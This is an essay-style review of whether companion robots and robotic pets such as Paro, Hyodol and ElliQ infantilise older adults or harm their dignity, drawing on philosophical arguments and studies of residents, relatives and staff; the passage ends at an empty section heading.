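# Infantilisation and loss of dignity in companion robots and robotic pets for older adults

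## What infantilisation means and which robots raise the question

Companion robots are devices meant to give people company through touch, movement or talk. Those used by older adults include child-like dolls, talking tabletop machines, and robotic pets such as a furry seal that wriggles when stroked. Care homes use them to calm and cheer residents with dementia. Relatives and local governments also give them to older people who live alone, and several of the talking devices remind people to do things like take a pill.

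Robotic pets and dolls look like toys, which most people associate with children. Critics therefore worry that the devices infantilise the adults who receive them and take away their dignity. "Infantilisation" and "dignity" each have more than one meaning, so a woman who wonders whether a robotic cat would demean her father needs to know which meaning she has in mind.

### Treating an adult as a child

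Infantilisation is treating an adult as a child, in speech, in activities or in who makes decisions, whether or not the person notices. Flynn (2021), in *Infantilisation in Care, Community and Cognitive Disability*, found that philosophers had used the word without examining it, and built a theory from research in care settings and the testimony of infantilised adults. In Flynn's account, someone infantilises an adult by conceiving of them as having "the subjectivity or personhood of a child" and behaving accordingly. This treatment has four features. Carers use baby talk, called elderspeak when it is aimed at older people. They offer activities and rooms suited to small children. They assume that the person has no sexual or romantic life. They also expect no development, which Flynn calls stasis, so they treat the adult as a child who will never grow up.

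Flynn distinguishes infantilisation from paternalism, which means limiting someone's choices for their own good. A paternalist thinks another adult has poor judgement on some matter but still sees them as an adult. Colonial officials, for example, denied their subjects education and the vote on the ground that the subjects could not reason well enough, but did not use baby talk with them or confine them to nursery games. A son who switches on a robot's medicine reminder against his mother's wishes is acting paternalistically, perhaps with good reason. If he picks a voice that tells her she has been a good girl, he is infantilising her, and a good reason for the reminder does not excuse the voice. Making decisions for someone gradually becomes infantilising when the decisions extend beyond a particular difficulty to everything, as a parent's do for a toddler.

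Knowing that a person is competent does not reliably stop others from infantilising them. Flynn cites a study in which medical students spoke to patients with cerebral palsy as though to infants, even though they knew in advance that the patients had a physical disability and no cognitive impairment. Flynn also describes a friend of the philosopher Sophia Isako Wong who gave Wong's adult brother Leo, who has Down syndrome, a toy fire truck for his birthday, although she had heard him talk about his hobbies, which included opera and basketball. A robotic pet can be similarly infantilising if the giver chose it for "an old person", but it can be a well-judged gift to a man who has always kept cats and no longer can.

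Much of this treatment in later life comes from benevolent ageism, the kindly prejudice that older people are warm but incompetent. *Benevolent Ageism* (Bisconti, Sublett and Chasteen, 2020) links this prejudice to excessive accommodation. *Expanding Benevolent Ageism* (Sublett and Bisconti, 2019) surveyed 135 people aged 65 and over about their experience of it. Their answers grouped into unwanted help, protective assistance with thinking, and condescending endearment, all distinct from open hostility.

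### Three harms that come apart

Suppose a retired engineer tells his daughter that he misses his cat, and she asks whether he would like a robotic one. He says yes, but when visitors come he feels foolish with it on his lap and pushes it under a cushion. Nobody has treated him as a child, but he feels patronised, meaning that he feels talked down to or taken for incapable. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, argue that such a feeling matters morally in itself, even though a machine cannot intend an insult. Their examples of speech that seems harmless but offends in context include unnecessary help and patronising flattery or pity. They label the flattery "infantilisation", though they describe something closer to an impression in the listener. An older adult with a history of being talked down to may get that impression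 from a line that a younger user would not notice.

Conversely, a person can be infantilised without minding it. A woman with advanced dementia might stroke a robotic seal with evident pleasure while a care assistant praises her in a sing-song voice for playing so nicely. She would not complain if interviewed, but the assistant is still infantilising her. The seal is only the occasion for this treatment, and the assistant might speak to her the same way while she eats a bowl of soup.

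A person can also become less capable without either of these things happening. *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots* (Wilson and Tickle-Degnen, 2018) describes a hypothetical robot that helps an older adult sort pills into a grid. If the person misplaces a pill and the robot stays silent for a while, the person may spot the mistake unaided. If the robot says only that there is an error, a person who cannot find it may lose confidence and give up. People who receive more help than they need may come to depend on it and use their own abilities less. Wilson and Tickle-Degnen draw this point from occupational therapy, where therapists help only when a task would otherwise stall. Too much help can have this effect even if the user likes the robot's voice and her family treats her with respect. After a year, she may no longer know which pill she takes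 in the evening.

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) make a similar distinction in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, a review of 43 papers on social robots in care, education and the home. They place the risk that users find the interaction humiliating under the value of honour, and the risk that users become physically dependent on the robot under autonomy.

Separating these harms is useful in practice because each needs its own evidence. Researchers can learn whether someone feels patronised by asking her or by watching for wincing and avoidance. To learn whether other people treat her as a child, they have to observe those people. Lost skills show up only when she does the task without help. A satisfaction survey, the most common way of judging these products, can detect the first harm but gives almost no evidence of the others.

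### Which kind of dignity is at stake

Whether a robot can take away someone's dignity depends on the kind of dignity meant. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt distinguishes four kinds. *Menschenwürde*, the German term for the worth that every human being has equally, lasts as long as the person does. A carer can fail to honour it, but neither a carer nor a robotic seal can reduce it. Dignity of merit comes with rank or office, and it rises and falls with them. Dignity of moral stature depends on a person's own deeds, so people lose it by behaving badly, not by owning a doll.

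That leaves dignity of identity, a person's self-respect and standing in others' eyes. In Nordenfelt's scheme it depends on the integrity of body and mind and, often though not always, on the person's self-image. Other people's conduct can damage it, and so can illness and ageing, with no one at fault. This is the kind of dignity that a companion robot puts at risk. The qualification "though not always" matters because dignity of identity also includes how others regard a person. If staff come to see the contented woman with the seal as the ward's little girl, she has lost some of that dignity without knowing it, even if her self-image is unharmed.

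Wilson and Tickle-Degnen apply the same idea to assistive machines. They describe dignity of identity as the self-respect of an individual with autonomy, a history, a future and relationships, and they argue that help which does not match a person's needs can weaken their ability and wish to choose how to do a task. On this view, losing skills is also a loss of dignity. But frailty alone lowers dignity of identity, so a relative who notices the change after a robot arrives cannot assume the robot caused it.

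### What makes the treatment wrong

Explaining why anyone should object to kindly meant baby talk is harder than it looks. Cureton's *Treating Disabled Adults as Children* sets out the difficulty within the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who held that people must treat one another as ends in themselves and never merely as means. A carer could respect all of a disabled woman's basic rights and recognise her intrinsic worth, and still speak to her condescendingly or press unwanted help on her. If she gets everything that respect for persons demands, it is unclear how the carer has disrespected her.

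Cureton answers that Kant also describes a more specific respect, which people owe each other according to their situation or "station". A disabled adult who can run her own life holds the station of a competent adult decision maker, and treating her like a child puts her in the wrong category. As a rough comparison, an officer who addresses an equal as a recruit wrongs her even though he denies her no human right. On this account, a well-meaning, affectionate carer can still wrong a person by mistaking her station, whether or not that person notices.

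It fits a person with advanced dementia less well. She may no longer be able to decide about money, medicine or where to live, and a sceptic could say that a carer who treats her as a six-year-old has judged her status about right. Flynn replies that comparing her abilities on some task with a child's may give a carer a rough guide to how to help, but that thinking of her as a child erases the eighty years she has lived. Jongsma and Schweda (2018) reach a similar conclusion in *Return to childhood?*, which examines the old idea that dementia returns people to childhood. They call this idea a cultural trope and ask carers to take seriously the personality, values and preferences that people have formed over a lifetime.

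This seems the better basis for decisions about robots in dementia care, because it does not depend on how much capacity the person still has. It also gives carers specific things to find out, such as whether the person liked animals or hated fuss.

### The devices

Paro, a robotic seal from Japan, has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and posture. It moves its head and flippers, blinks, and cries like a baby seal. Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, put its price at about €6,000. The Joy for All cats and dogs are much simpler battery-powered robots that respond to petting with purrs, meows or barks and a few movements. They cost roughly €110 to €130 each when Koh and colleagues wrote, and organisations in the United States had by then handed out more than 20,000 of them.

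Lovot, from the Japanese company Groove X, is a soft, warm robot on wheels with large animated eyes. It uses cameras, microphones and touch sensors to recognise people and follow them around, and it lifts its arms until somebody picks it up. It coos but does not speak. Because it does not look like a real animal, users are less likely to mistake it for a living creature than they are a lifelike robotic cat, but its babyish looks raise the question of childishness as much as a doll's do.

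Hyodol is a doll in the form of a seven-year-old grandchild. Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026), an AFP report, describes one with pigtails and a pink gingham dress. Its speech comes partly from ChatGPT and partly from scripts that the company's head, Kim Ji-hee, based on interviews with older Koreans. When the user comes home, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day". It asks for pats on the head, sings, gives reminders about meals and medicine, and says "I love you". If the user has consented, it also sends welfare workers recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain. The company counted about 14,500 in use in South Korea in June 2026, including those owned by individuals, rented out by governments and kept in nursing homes. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026), published in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that month,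 reported that 185 local governments had adopted it. *‘말벗 AI’에 의존하는 노인들* (구, 2026) reported that 124 local governments use Chorongi, a competing plush care doll.

ElliQ, from Intuition Robotics, looks more like a lamp than a living thing. It starts and holds conversations, suggests wellness activities, and reminds people about medicine and appointments. The Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) reports that it was in thousands of American homes as of October.

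The worry about childishness differs from robot to robot. With a robotic pet, it concerns the object itself and what people say when they hand it over. ElliQ is not a toy, so the worry is about its tone of voice and who decides when it speaks. Hyodol is unusual because the doll plays the child and the owner plays the grandparent. Kim deliberately made it dependent, reasoning that people who have spent their lives providing for a family feel empty once nobody needs them. But Flynn lists dolls among the nursery decorations that researchers have found in care homes. Although it is made to seem dependent, the doll also supervises its owner's meals and pills, and Ma and Van Trieste, in *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, describe it as "a kind of caregiver".

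### Living independently and living with dementia

Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old former hairdresser who spoke to AFP, lives alone in a small apartment and fell into severe depression after back surgery. Her municipality gave her a Hyodol doll. She told the reporters that people hurt her and the doll does not. She can say what she thinks of the doll, hide it in a cupboard or send it back. Someone can ask users like her whether the device feels patronising. The University of Texas researchers who are placing ElliQ with people aged 65 and over for about eight weeks take this approach, and their lead investigator, Melissa Morrow, counts it as a finding when the robot does not fit into someone's life. Such users are least likely to report gradual harms, such as no longer keeping track of their own pills, because they have little occasion to notice them.

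People with dementia often do not choose the robot themselves. A nurse or relative chooses it, and if the person cannot give formal consent, the nurse or relative has to rely on assent and dissent, the spoken or unspoken signs that she accepts or refuses something at that moment. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which some people with dementia treated robotic pets as real animals and took comfort from them. This benefit raises a question about deception that hardly arises for Bang. A person with dementia in a care home is also more exposed to condescension than Bang is, and may be unable to report it. In the focus groups for *Unveiling the metaphors of (in)formal care*, family and paid caregivers commonly likened people with dementia to children, and one said of a seventy-year-old woman that "she is truly a child". If carers already see someone this way, seeing her hold a doll may confirm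 their view. It is also harder to judge whether a robot has made her lose skills, because dementia takes skills away with or without a machine.

The two groups overlap. Many people with early dementia still live at home, and talking devices have begun to reach people with more advanced disease. Hospitals and care homes in France were testing conversational robots with Alzheimer's patients in September 2026, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026). A user may also move from one group to the other. Someone who agrees at 78 to let a doll share recordings of her sleep and moods may still have the doll at 83, when she has dementia and no longer remembers agreeing.

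## Weighing the objection that robotic companions demean older people

Sony once advertised AIBO, its plastic robotic dog, as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002) took such claims seriously and argued that giving such robots to lonely older people as companions is foolish and often unethical. The complaint is still current. In UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), a dog lover calls the robotic dog "an imposter", while the company Tombot seeks approval from the US Food and Drug Administration for its own robotic dog, Jennie. Critics raise several different objections, and answering one may not answer another.

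### Love for the wrong object

Sparrow argues that a dog can share an afternoon with its owner and be loyal to her because it has experiences. It also needs her, and the walks and trips to the vet are much of what ties her to it. A robot has no experiences and only imitates a creature that does. Sparrow concedes that a good enough imitation might produce every feeling a real pet produces, and that some people have no other chance of having those feelings.

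Sparrow denies, however, that the feelings are worth having. He thinks love and companionship improve a life only when they have a suitable object. An owner may be fond of a robot as she might be fond of a car or an old settee, but he calls anything beyond that "morally deplorable sentimentality". She can love it as she would love a dog only if she believes, perhaps without realising it, that it loves her back. In believing this, she deludes herself and neglects what he calls a weak duty to see the world accurately. Designers who intend or foresee her mistake do something worse, because they encourage it.

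Sparrow compares this with connecting an aged grandmother to a virtual reality machine. In the simulation she attends balls and goes skiing, while her body lies in a drab nursing home room with few visitors. He thinks hardly anyone would call this an acceptable answer to her loneliness, even if she agreed to it.

Sparrow's claim about hidden belief is the most doubtful part of the argument. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, denies that these attachments involve sentimentality, drawing on work about why people respond emotionally to characters they know to be fictional. A theatregoer who weeps for Cordelia does not believe, even unconsciously, that a woman has died on the stage. Sparrow infers the belief from the strength of the feeling, so no owner's sincere denial could count against his claim. Some people also plainly enjoy a robot while knowing what it is.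 Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, describe a man with dementia who talked happily about his old pets while handling the robotic seal, and told it, "whoever made you was very clever".

The comparison with fiction is limited because a play ends after a few hours, while a robotic companion can take up someone's time every day. Sparrow also objects to spending time and energy on a one-sided relationship. That should worry the family of a woman who stops having lunch with her friends so that she can stay in with a robotic cat, whether or not she believes the cat is alive.

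Russell Blackford's reply to Sparrow, *Robots and Reality* (2012), argues that even if people owe it to themselves to see the world accurately, they may still indulge in some make-believe. Sparrow can say little against this, since he calls the duty weak and admits that some self-deception does people good. On that basis, it is hard to condemn an hour of pretending with a robotic cat if the person would otherwise have spent that hour frightened. The skiing grandmother is a poor comparison because the machine has taken over her whole life.

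Sparrow has no objection to a robot given purely as entertainment, which he ranks with "a television, a video game or a spinning top". He objects when an adult takes the robot seriously, whereas critics who worry about infantilisation object to it because it is a toy. A relative who openly presents a robotic cat as a bit of fun will satisfy Sparrow but may still offend these critics.

### What the gift says about the giver

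*In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) shifts attention from the owner's feelings to the people who supply the robot. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that most of us want to be loved and cared for, and would not settle for a false belief that we are. Someone who makes an older woman happy by letting her think a robot cares about her does not fulfil that wish. He also manages her feelings as though she were an object, which Kant's ethics forbids even when the aim is her happiness. They conclude that using robots where people need care, companionship and affection shows "a gross lack of respect for older persons".

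Part of their case is economic. When they wrote, staff accounted for 75 to 80 per cent of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, and they expected managers to use robots to replace staff whatever the designers intended. For many frail people, the cleaner or the aide who washes them is the only regular company. When a cleaner moves an armchair because a resident asks, another person has given weight to her wishes, which a machine moving the chair could not do.

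A robotic seal does not clean or wash anyone, so it threatens human company less directly than a robot that does. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) imagine a family leaving Granny alone for longer, reassuring itself that she has "got the robot to talk to". This can happen even if she adores the robot and nobody has deceived her about it.

Defenders of robots answer that human care is not always dignified either. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry because they would have changed the sheets. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, also describes a man with dementia who had visits from 106 different carers in the year before he died. She cites inspectors in England who found that about 90 per cent of people in care received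 dignified treatment that met their needs and about 10 per cent received poor care.

Sparrow returned to the point in *Robots in aged care* (2015), arguing that robots can provide neither respect nor recognition. He observes that when human carers fail to provide them, people widely acknowledge a moral failing. That is true, but the acknowledgement does not help the man waiting for the bottle. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest a robotic wheelchair that would take such a patient to the toilet when he asked. This would have spared him the humiliation, while a robotic seal would not have helped. Bad human care is therefore a good argument for machines that give people control over their own bodies, but a much weaker one for companion robots.

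Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll to test whether a use of robots is respectful. A representative group of older people would spend time with roboticists and their critics, then vote. The organisers would have to offer real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person, because a choice between a robot and nothing would be rigged. The Sparrows expect participants to reject most of the proposed uses. Such a poll would be a sensible way to decide what a government should fund, but a daughter could not use it to find out whether her own father would like a robotic dog. She would have to ask him, and she too would need to offer real alternatives.

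### Toys and second childhood

Sharkey and Sharkey take the charge of infantilisation from disputes about doll therapy, in which carers give people with dementia a doll to hold. Harry Cayton, a critic of the practice, thinks it assumes a second childhood, an idea he finds dispiriting and believes encourages authoritarian care focused on what people have lost. The same objection applies to robots that are simply dolls with sensors and motors, such as My Real Baby, which sucks its thumb and cries when nobody feeds it.

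This argument relies on the unstated premise that holding a child's object puts an adult in a child's position. Adults often have such objects, and nobody thinks they should lose control of their bank accounts as a result. Primo Puel, a Japanese doll that giggles and asks for cuddles, began as a stand-in boyfriend for young single women and then became unexpectedly popular with elderly ones. According to Lancaster University's summary, Mark Coeckelbergh's 2010 reply to the Sparrows likens relationships with robots to those that children have with teddy bears and adults have with pets and favourite gadgets.

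Sharkey and Sharkey add that people are more likely to see a robot as a "cool gadget" than as a doll. They cite research by Sherry Turkle in which older people felt free to play with robots because the researchers presented this as a grown-up activity. Sharkey and Wood make a similar point about Paro: today's adults did not have robotic seals as children, so the seal lacks a doll's childish associations. Both observations depend on circumstances, since a gadget demonstrated by a researcher can become a toy when an aide drops it in someone's lap. Novelty also wears off. Residents of one Japanese care home enjoyed a talking robot called ifbot for about a month before it ended up alone in a corner. The home's director said that stuffed animals were more popular.

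The solicitor's soft toys are harmless partly because nobody doubts that she is a competent adult. A care home resident whose competence people already question can lose their respect more easily. Sharkey (2014) discusses "comportment dignity", which concerns whether someone's outward bearing fits what society expects, and suggests that a robotic pet could damage it by drawing a person into child-like behaviour. Other people's attitudes to the person might then change, and eventually the person's self-image might too. This is the best version of the worry about toys because it does not assume that cuddling a robotic seal is degrading in itself. The harm comes through onlookers' attitudes, which carers can do something about.

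Banning the robots would be a poor solution. A manager who removes robotic cats because they look childish is also patronising residents, by denying them, because of their age, a pleasure that other adults pursue freely. Relatives can make the same mistake, although they may also know something that staff do not. For example, *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) reports that one son said his father was not the type to cuddle a soft toy. These points support letting a resident keep a robotic cat she has shown she wants, but they do not justify giving one to everyone over eighty.

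### What else she could be doing

Sharkey (2014) opens with an imagined old lady who has had no human visitors for days. A humanoid robot brings her food and tells her to eat it all up. She goes back to stroking her robotic seal and tells it, "At least you give my life some meaning". Most readers will find this bleak, although she is neither deceived nor unwilling, and has some affection for the seal.

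Sharkey uses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach to explain what is wrong. On this account, a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of ten capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things. They include bodily health, play, emotional attachment and affiliation with others. A person can have an opportunity without using it, as when someone fasts despite being able to eat, whereas a starving person lacks the opportunity.

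Sharkey and Wood apply Nussbaum's capabilities approach to Paro, a robotic seal. The seal may give a withdrawn person more chances to talk with others, something to nurture, and an occasion to laugh. They cite a randomised trial with 40 residents of a retirement home, in which loneliness fell among those who joined group sessions with Paro compared with those who did other activities such as bus trips, bingo or crafts. But Nussbaum's account of affiliation also includes "the social bases of self-respect and non-humiliation". If the seal is the only activity on offer, a neglected person may play with it and feel humiliated.

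Two women stroking identical seals can thus be in very different positions if one has turned down bingo to do it and the other has nothing else to do. For a caregiver, this approach is more practical than arguing about whether seals are childish, because she can check the week's timetable for alternatives. It works less well when someone can no longer compare options, and Sharkey accepts that it needs further work to fit the circumstances of people late in life.

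### Playing along and being taken in

An adult who knowingly plays along with a robot seems to lose no dignity. Sharkey and Sharkey compare this to the willing suspension of disbelief. Even Sparrow, in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, objects only that acting out good behaviour with robots is morally neutral at best, and many respectable pastimes are morally neutral.

A person who mistakes the robot for a live animal has done nothing shameful. Sparrow makes an exception for such people, whose spontaneous kindness may be a real virtue if their mistake is forgivable. In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) asks how much illusion it takes to get in the way of virtue. This is a fair question, since many users probably have no firm view about what the robot is.

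When an older woman believes her robot cat is alive, the people around her know something she does not, and her standing depends on how they use that knowledge. A care assistant may wink at a colleague over her head. She may worry that the cat has not eaten, or fall while fetching it milk. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) warn that an illusion of sentience can encourage misplaced trust and lead people to use robots as company for the vulnerable when they should not. Sharkey and Wood also cite experiments in which people who had been made to feel lonely became more likely to see human qualities in things, so the people most likely to receive a robot may also be the most easily misled.

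It is unclear how often users are mistaken. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, reviewed 26 studies and could not establish which features of a robot mislead people. Researchers also disagree on what counts as deception. Some apply the word to any robot that gives human-like social cues, and others only to cases where someone believes the robot is a real person or animal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the illusion may be what makes the robots therapeutic. If they are right, Sparrow's claim that the comfort depends on a mistake would be correct for at least some people with dementia.

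How carers behave also matters. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, whose work Wang and colleagues describe, ranks ways of misleading a person with dementia, from distraction and going along with a belief at the mild end to outright lies, which she allows only as a last resort to prevent harm. Staff who let a woman stroke her robotic cat undisturbed are near the mild end, but they will be in a harder position if she asks directly whether it is alive.

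### A robot her earlier self would have hated

Irene, an invented case, ran a secondary school for twenty years. At 74, soon after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, she visits a care home where residents are nursing robotic cats. She tells her son that she would find nursing one humiliating and that he must never let it happen to her, and he writes this down. At 82 she lives in a home herself, where she picks up a robotic cat left on a chair. She now holds it for an hour every day after lunch, hums to it, and no longer paces the corridor. She remembers nothing of the instruction, but her son asks the staff to take the cat away.

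The son's best argument comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). Dworkin separates experiential interests, such as enjoying oneself and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole good by her own standards. He argues that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character. A competent person may therefore decide how others should treat her after she loses capacity, a right he calls precedent autonomy. His example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's who is visibly happy. If Margo had refused life-saving treatment in advance while competent, doctors who treated her now would, in his view, violate her autonomy, however much she was enjoying her days.

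On Dworkin's view, the staff and the son must first work out what kind of wish Irene expressed. If she simply disliked tacky toys, the wish was a matter of taste, which can change. If never being indulged was part of how she understood herself, the wish still binds them, and they should remove the cat and find her another comfort, perhaps music or someone to sit with her. Dworkin accepts that people may have good reasons to go against an earlier wish, but he insists they admit that they are overriding the person's autonomy.

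Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people have no settled plan for their life as a whole and take things as they come. Someone making a decision in advance also knows little about what dementia will be like for her, and she cannot reconsider once she has it. Her interests may change so much that the earlier decision no longer serves them. Dresser would have caregivers attend to the person as she is now. They would let Irene keep the cat, watch whether she reaches for it and settles, and take it away if it began to distress her.

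This disagreement rests on whether Irene at 82 is the same person she was at 74. Deusdad (2024), in *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia*, contrasts accounts that base identity on memory and self-awareness with accounts, such as Tom Kitwood's, in which other people help sustain someone's personhood. On the memory-based accounts, the headteacher has largely gone and there is little obligation to follow her instruction. On accounts like Kitwood's, she is still there, partly because her son remembers who she was, so what she said at 74 should be considered.

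Dresser has the better argument about the cat itself. Taking it away would deprive Irene of an hour of calm each day and cause distress that she could not make sense of. Unlike Margo's case, hers involves no life-or-death decision. But the staff can still guard against the humiliation Irene feared. They can address her as they would any retired headteacher, refuse to photograph her with the cat for the newsletter, and, unless she objects, put it aside when former colleagues visit. Her instruction would have been a good reason not to offer her a cat in the first place. If she merely tolerated it when an aide put it in her lap, she would have no present pleasure to weigh against her earlier wish, and the son should prevail.

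### Questions that evidence could answer

Parts of the dispute depend on facts that researchers, and sometimes families, can find out. But no trial could show whether love for a machine is worthless, or whether a woman's decisions at 74 should bind her at 82.

- **Do the people who benefit think that the robot is alive?** Sparrow's objection needs the comfort to depend on the mistake. Researchers could ask users what the robot is, note whether they try to feed it, and compare how much the two groups benefit.
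- **Does the robot add to human company or replace it?** A family or care home could log visits and conversations for several weeks before and after it arrives. Sharkey and Wood cite studies in which residents talked to each other more around Paro, but these mostly involved group settings and say little about a seal left with someone who lives alone.
- **Do other people treat her more like a child when she has it?** An observer could compare how the same staff speak to her when she is holding the robot and when she is holding a cup of tea.
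- **Does she still choose it when there is something else to do?** Sharkey and Sharkey point out that someone in solitary confinement might benefit from a robot and would benefit far more from friendly company. A fair test would offer the robot alongside a visitor or a hand massage.
- **Do earlier objections predict later distress?** Researchers could record people's views of robotic pets soon after diagnosis and follow them for some years. If most of those who expected to feel humiliated later enjoyed the robots, Dresser's doubts about foresight would gain support. If many recoiled, caregivers would have reason to trust the earlier wish.

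## What older people, relatives and staff report

Few care home residents who have held a companion robot tell researchers that it demeans them. Older people who live independently object more often, usually because the robot suggests that they are frail. Some relatives and staff worry on residents' behalf. These answers show whether people feel patronised or expect others to, but they are weak evidence about infantilisation itself, because none of the researchers set out to observe whether carers began treating anyone like a child.

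### Care home residents

Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, describe the use of two robots in Canadian care homes. Thirty-six residents, averaging 87 years old, met Lovot, a wheeled robot that prompts people to pick it up. Ten others, all with dementia, met Paro, a robotic seal. Sessions lasted 5 to 30 minutes, with help from staff, students or relatives. Most residents reported no feeling of infantilisation, and the homes welcomed both robots. However, two women in the Lovot group said the robots were meant for other people, who were "more needy" or less capable.

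Two out of 36, or about 6 per cent, does not measure how often Lovot makes residents feel patronised, because Hung and colleagues call their cases selected examples and do not report asking everyone the same question. The women objected to being classed with the needy, which is not quite the same as complaining of being treated as children. Their objection was a way of defending their dignity of identity, and either of them might have thought Lovot suitable for another resident.

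In other homes, the evidence about residents comes from staff. The recreational therapists interviewed for *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* saw first reactions to Paro that ranged from dismissal to excitement. One therapist thought more than half the residents were really interested, while other residents considered it "a load of rubbish". Another went back to residents who had been wary, and some of them then stroked the seal. Residents may dismiss the seal because they find it insulting or because they find it dull, so it is hard to tell the reason from a dismissal alone. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO*, a review of earlier research, cites cases in which people looked embarrassed with the seal, and studies in which caregivers and staff raised the concern that users might feel treated like children.

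Some researchers have observed people who could not be interviewed. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* reports how often people with mild to moderate dementia and people with severe dementia talked, laughed, stroked the animal or made a negative face when presented with Paro and a toy lion. Of the participants, 72 per cent cuddled Paro. People with mild to moderate dementia made negative faces more often at the lion than at Paro, but the severe group showed no such difference. These counts show whether people like the object, but not whether they feel talked down to.

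### Older people who live independently

*Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 interview and focus-group studies with people aged 65 and over. Sixteen of the studies covered robots, and the others covered devices such as home sensors, wearable monitors and tablets. Stigma or infantilisation came up in 13 of the 70. Mostly, participants rejected home sensors and similar monitors because they saw them as equipment for people with serious disabilities, not for people like themselves. The more specific complaint that a device was childish or demeaning concerned robots and appeared in three studies. Asked about the talking robot ElliQ, a man called Craig said, "Crazy. I do think I'm a bit more intelligent than that."

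These figures count studies, so they cannot be turned into a percentage of older people. A study counts once whether one participant was irritated or a whole focus group felt insulted. Worries about who would see personal data came up in 24 studies and worries about surveillance in 19. These counts are weak evidence that older people mind being watched more than being treated as children, because 41 of the 70 studies were about sensors and similar monitors, which naturally prompt talk of surveillance. The search ended in March 2022, so the review contains nothing on dolls that converse through ChatGPT.

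In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025) studied robots in the home with 90 people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. About a third were older adults who already received care, and the rest were their relatives and professional carers. Most of the older adults tried a small tabletop robot called Misty at home, for six weeks in Italy, two in Switzerland and one in the Netherlands. The Dutch also spent a week with Lizz, a similar robot shown on a tablet screen. Misty spoke reminders and suggestions that the carers had typed into an app, but it could not respond to anything the person said.

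Some of these older adults were ashamed to have a robot in the house because they took it as a sign that they needed care, which they found stigmatising. Others thought it would be more useful to somebody frailer, and one Dutch participant suggested people "a bit further in the dementia process". Hofstede and colleagues do not say how many people felt ashamed. Participants also showed plenty of affection for the robot. They gave it names, and some expected to miss it.

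It is also unclear when the shame began. Hofstede and colleagues report in their results that people expressed it while the researchers were installing the robot, but suggest in their discussion that such feelings emerge only after prolonged use at home. This matters to relatives because asking on the first day, or after an afternoon's trial, would miss shame that develops later, such as once neighbours have seen the robot. The interviewers took notes but made no recordings, so no one can check what was said.

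Hofstede and colleagues offer two explanations for participants' remark that the robot would suit someone frailer. The participants may have been the wrong users for it, or they may have overestimated their own abilities. The second explanation has some support, since carers thought the medicine reminders valuable and the older adults said they followed them, even though they denied that the robot influenced them. But someone who says they do not need reminding may be right, and attributing their answer to poor self-knowledge already treats them as less capable than they claim to be. Watching how they manage their pills without the robot would be a fairer test.

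Other studies suggest that people mind what a robot does at least as much as how it looks. In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter, 2026), 13 people aged 60 to 70 acted out everyday scenes in a simulated living room. Each tried two of four devices with the same abilities: a voice built into the house, an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat and a humanoid robot. Participants could ask the device whether they had taken their asthma medicine, but it also raised subjects uninvited, such as how often they had been to the toilet.

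Pemberton and colleagues used the participants' comments to identify four roles that a device could play. The roles differ in whether the person is willing to bond with the device and whether it leaves her in control of her own life.

| | Person feels less in control | Person feels in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to bond with it** | Carer (cat, humanoid) | Pet (cat, Alexa) |
| **Unwilling to bond with it** | Warden (humanoid, house voice) | Tool (Alexa, house voice) |

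The same device could play two roles, depending on the person and the scene. The cat looks most like a toy but was never a warden, while the humanoid often was. One participant said the humanoid "needs to not be so in your face", and another, Jenny, did not want to feel "nagged". A robot that comments on an adult's toilet visits supervises her much as a parent supervises a small child, even if it looks grown-up. For people like Jenny, replacing a furry robot with a sleek one would not remove the offence if the new one gave more orders.

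The study had only two or three people for each pair of devices, and nobody lived with a robot. The participants were also younger than most people who receive one. Pemberton and colleagues cite earlier work with older participants that had similar findings. Coghlan and colleagues found that 20 people aged 65 to 90 preferred a robot to be a tool or a pet, because these roles preserved their dignity and autonomy. They also found that fear of looking dependent put people off having a robot. Dosso and colleagues interviewed older adults and care partners, who worried about stigma and infantilisation, particularly when the robot was used in public. An older person may therefore enjoy a robotic pet at home but refuse to take it to a day centre.

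### Relatives and the wording of the question

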